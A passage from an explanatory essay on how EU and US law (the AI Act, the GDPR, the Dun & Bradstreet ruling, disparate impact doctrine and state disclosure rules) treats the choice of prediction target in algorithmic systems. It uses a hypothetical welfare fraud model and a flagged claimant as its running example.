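| Rejected alternatives | Give the rationale for key design choices | The option of training only on investigated households |
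| Who decided | Have the people responsible sign the test reports | The name of whoever chose the target |
| Linking assumption | State the assumptions about the data | Evidence that the assumption is true |
| Refuting evidence | Test against measures and thresholds set in advance | Any test that compares the labels with real fraud |

The duties also apply outside supervised learning. They cover the reward function of a reinforcement learning system, because that is what the system optimizes for, and the choice of features for a clustering program, because that is a key design choice. Article 10 is narrower. It applies in full only to high-risk systems that developers train with data, and for other high-risk systems it covers only the data used for testing.

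The Act regulates the quality of the data as well as the paperwork. Providers must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. The fraud model's outputs do, because each flag leads to an investigation that may produce another "fraud" label in the north. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The company could argue that its labels contain no errors because they all match the city's records. The Act doesn't settle whether a label that matches the records is an error if the records measure the wrong thing.

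### When the duties apply

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit and public benefits. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted one the following July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, moved the date for these uses to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The wording of Article 10(2) and Annex IV did not change.

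A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. If a public authority uses the system, however, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If the city starts using the fraud model in 2027, the company may therefore have until 2030 to write its documentation. A hiring model that a private employer buys in the same year could be exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly.

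The exemption could discourage developers from replacing a bad target with a better one, because the replacement may count as a significant change and bring the system under the Act.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The fraud model very probably counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give that classification to a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and leaves the decision to a human case handler, because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay or refusal. But Annex III's entry on credit scoring exempts tools for detecting financial fraud, so a bank's program for spotting forged income statements would normally fall outside it.

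Under the same draft, a program that scores job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The clinic's cost model would probably be high-risk if a public authority ran the clinic, since the draft includes tools that decide who gets priority for home care. The entry on benefits and health services covers a private clinic only if it acts for a public authority. No entry in Annex III obviously covers the supermarket's water monitor or the program that chooses which customer to phone.

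### Who can read the documentation

Providers write the technical documentation for national authorities and for *notified bodies*, the organizations that certify products. They don't have to publish it or give it to the people the system affects.

Article 13 requires developers to give deployers instructions for use that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and whatever deployers need to interpret its output. The city should therefore learn what a high score means, but the instructions need not explain why the company chose repayment orders or what else it considered. They must include information about the training data and about performance for particular groups only "when appropriate".

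The European Commission's *Article 86* gives Marta the right to ask the city to explain the system's role and the "main elements of the decision" if a decision based on the model's output significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The city could answer that a model flagged her claim, an investigator found an undeclared payment, and the city stopped her benefit. That answer may satisfy the article without mentioning the labels. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organization BEUC, argues that these explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. If courts accept that reading, Marta would have a stronger claim to know what the score measures.

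Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it. But the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, so people probably cannot rely on the article before then.

Marta may do better by complaining to an equality body, a public organization that helps enforce discrimination law. If an equality body needs documents created under the Act for its work, it can obtain them through the authority that supervises the market. The body could then compare the company's assumptions with the city's investigation records.

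### Meaningful information about the logic

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. This right, in Article 15, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with explicit consent. When the exception is a contract or consent, people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. A law that authorizes such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

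The EU's highest court interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet replied that its trade secrets excused it from disclosing more than it already had. Its earlier disclosures included a statement that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in 2019.

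CK then tried to have that ruling enforced. An expert appointed by another Austrian court listed what she should receive:

- the personal data used to calculate her score
- the mathematical formula
- the value assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert added that she should get a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

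This account would let CK check every sum in the calculation, but it would not include what the score was meant to predict. "Creditworthiness" could stand for a missed payment within a year, a debt collector's letter or a court judgment.

The CJEU ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind a decision, but not to the algorithm itself, according to the Data Protection Hub's summary of the case. It added that it may be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

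The court didn't say whether the "principles" include the target. They probably include what the target is, because a score means little to someone who doesn't know what it predicts. It is harder to argue that they include the reason for choosing that target, because the choice came before the company processed Marta's data, and the court was concerned with how a company uses a person's data to reach a result. A company could comply with the ruling and still give only what Hildebrandt calls causes.

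Such an explanation could reveal the target indirectly. If the city tells Marta that the model would not have flagged her if she had lived at a southern address, she can ask why her address matters. A truthful answer would have to mention where investigators looked in the past.

She must first show that Article 22 applies, and the city will reply that an investigator checks every flag. An earlier CJEU ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA weakens that reply. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a score can itself count as an automated decision when another organization "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Benefits are not contracts, but the reasoning could extend to them, particularly because the city withholds payment on the flag alone.

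Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap because it also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

### What each party would learn about the fraud model

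The table assumes that the AI Act's duties apply in full and that the company answers the questions honestly.

| Information | Regulator | City | Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fraud" means a past order to repay | Yes | Probably, because it needs this to interpret a score | Perhaps, if "principles" covers the target |
| Investigators checked the north more often | Yes, if the company describes how the data arose | Yes, from its own records | Not unless she asks about her address |
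| Why the company chose this label | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| The company could have used only investigated households | Only if the rationale mentions it | Not necessarily | No |
| Accuracy for different groups | Yes | When appropriate | No |
| What the flag did to her claim | Only if it investigates | Yes | Yes |

Marta learns the least about the label, though she is the person most likely to object to it. The city can learn more than the table shows. It holds the investigation records and can use them to test the label. Before signing the contract, it can also demand that the company explain its choice of label and disclose the alternatives it rejected.

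### A less discriminatory target in American law

The United States has no general equivalent of Annex IV. The main legal route for challenging a target is *disparate impact* doctrine, which applies when a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. For employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act sets out three steps:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice selects fewer people from a protected group.
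2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The choice of target can matter at the second and third steps. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for sales jobs. A model trained to predict revenue selects 40 men and 20 women for interviews, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.5. A model trained to predict how many customers a salesperson keeps selects 33 men and 27 women, which raises the ratio to 0.82. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If keeping customers serves the business equally well, the women can argue that the employer should have used that target.

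The employer may reply that the second model is worse at predicting revenue. But the legal question is about the employer's needs, so the court has to consider what the employer wanted from a good salesperson.

Proposing another target is difficult in practice because the employer holds the records needed to build and test one. A court can order the employer to hand over those records, but only after someone has sued, and a rejected applicant may not know that a model was involved.

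The federal government has also retreated from enforcing disparate impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give this enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules under Title VI, which prohibits discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private individuals from suing under such rules. Workers can still bring their own cases under Title VII, because Congress wrote the disparate impact test into that law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal it. In 2024 a federal judge let job applicants pursue a disparate impact claim against Workday, a company whose software screens applications.

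In the United States, Marta would therefore be in a weaker position than a rejected job applicant. If the agency received federal money, she could complain to the department that provided it, but she could not sue under that department's disparate impact rules.

### American disclosure rules

Health care has had the most specific federal disclosure rule. A 2024 regulation required developers of certified health-record software to let users see information about the predictive tools they supplied, including each tool's purpose, its inputs, what its output represented and how the developer had tested it. A nurse could have learned from this information that a tool predicted cost. The rule did not require developers to justify using cost as a proxy for need, and it did not give patients access to the information. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements as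 part of a wider deregulation programme.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit, with compliance due by January 2027. Businesses must tell people the purpose of the technology and, on request, explain its logic and how they used its output. As with the GDPR's right of access, it is unclear whether "logic" includes the target. The rules cover only businesses, so they would not help someone flagged by a welfare agency.

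Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, required developers to describe a system's purpose, limitations and training data to the organizations using it. Those organizations had to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision and a chance to appeal. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

People challenging a public body can sometimes have more success by relying on the constitutional right to due process. Teachers in Houston sued over value-added scores, which a private company calculated with a secret method. In 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to check the scores. The district later settled. The ruling was mainly about checking the calculation, but an agency that must defend its scores in court may also have to explain what they measure.

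### Trade secrets

Companies object that disclosure would reveal their work to competitors. The CJEU requires a company claiming a trade secret to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person seeking access may see. Lawyersweek's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that national law may not impose a general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

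The objection is much weaker for a target than for a formula. A competitor could use the exact weights in a credit score, but would gain little from learning that the label "fraud" stands for a past repayment order. The reasons for rejecting other targets may reveal more, since they can include the results of expensive experiments. A company could describe the rejected targets to the public in general terms and give the experimental results to the regulator.

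Public agencies also worry that people will use the information to avoid detection. This is a good reason to keep some features secret, because if claimants knew that the model flagged a certain pattern of bank transfers, some would change the pattern. Knowing how the company defined its labels would help them much less. EU and national law can restrict both the GDPR right and the right under Article 86, but a restriction that hides the features need not hide the definition of fraud.

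### Cost and enforcement

Some critics think the AI Act already requires too much of companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that it over-regulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment gained time but made mostly cosmetic changes. The European Union accepts part of this criticism, conceding in the amendment's introductory text that delays in standards and national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected.

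The amendment lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, submit their technical documentation on a simplified form. This is sensible if the form keeps a separate question about the target. The city could also begin testing the company's assumption using only its own records, by comparing how often investigators checked each district.

Weak enforcement is a more serious problem, partly because the technical standards that explain what compliance involves are unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that Europe's standards organizations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development.

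Outside certification won't fill the gap for most Annex III systems because, under the amendment, certification bodies are expected to assess only the biometric ones, such as face recognition. The company that built the fraud model would check its own documentation and declare that it complies. A regulator can ask to see the file, but may have no reason to until somebody complains.

Individual rights can also take years to enforce. CK won her case in Austria in October 2019, but the CJEU didn't rule until February 2025 on what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her about the refusal of a €10 phone contract. Someone whose housing benefit has stopped can't wait that long, so Marta needs a regulator or equality body that will examine the label before she can prove it is wrong.
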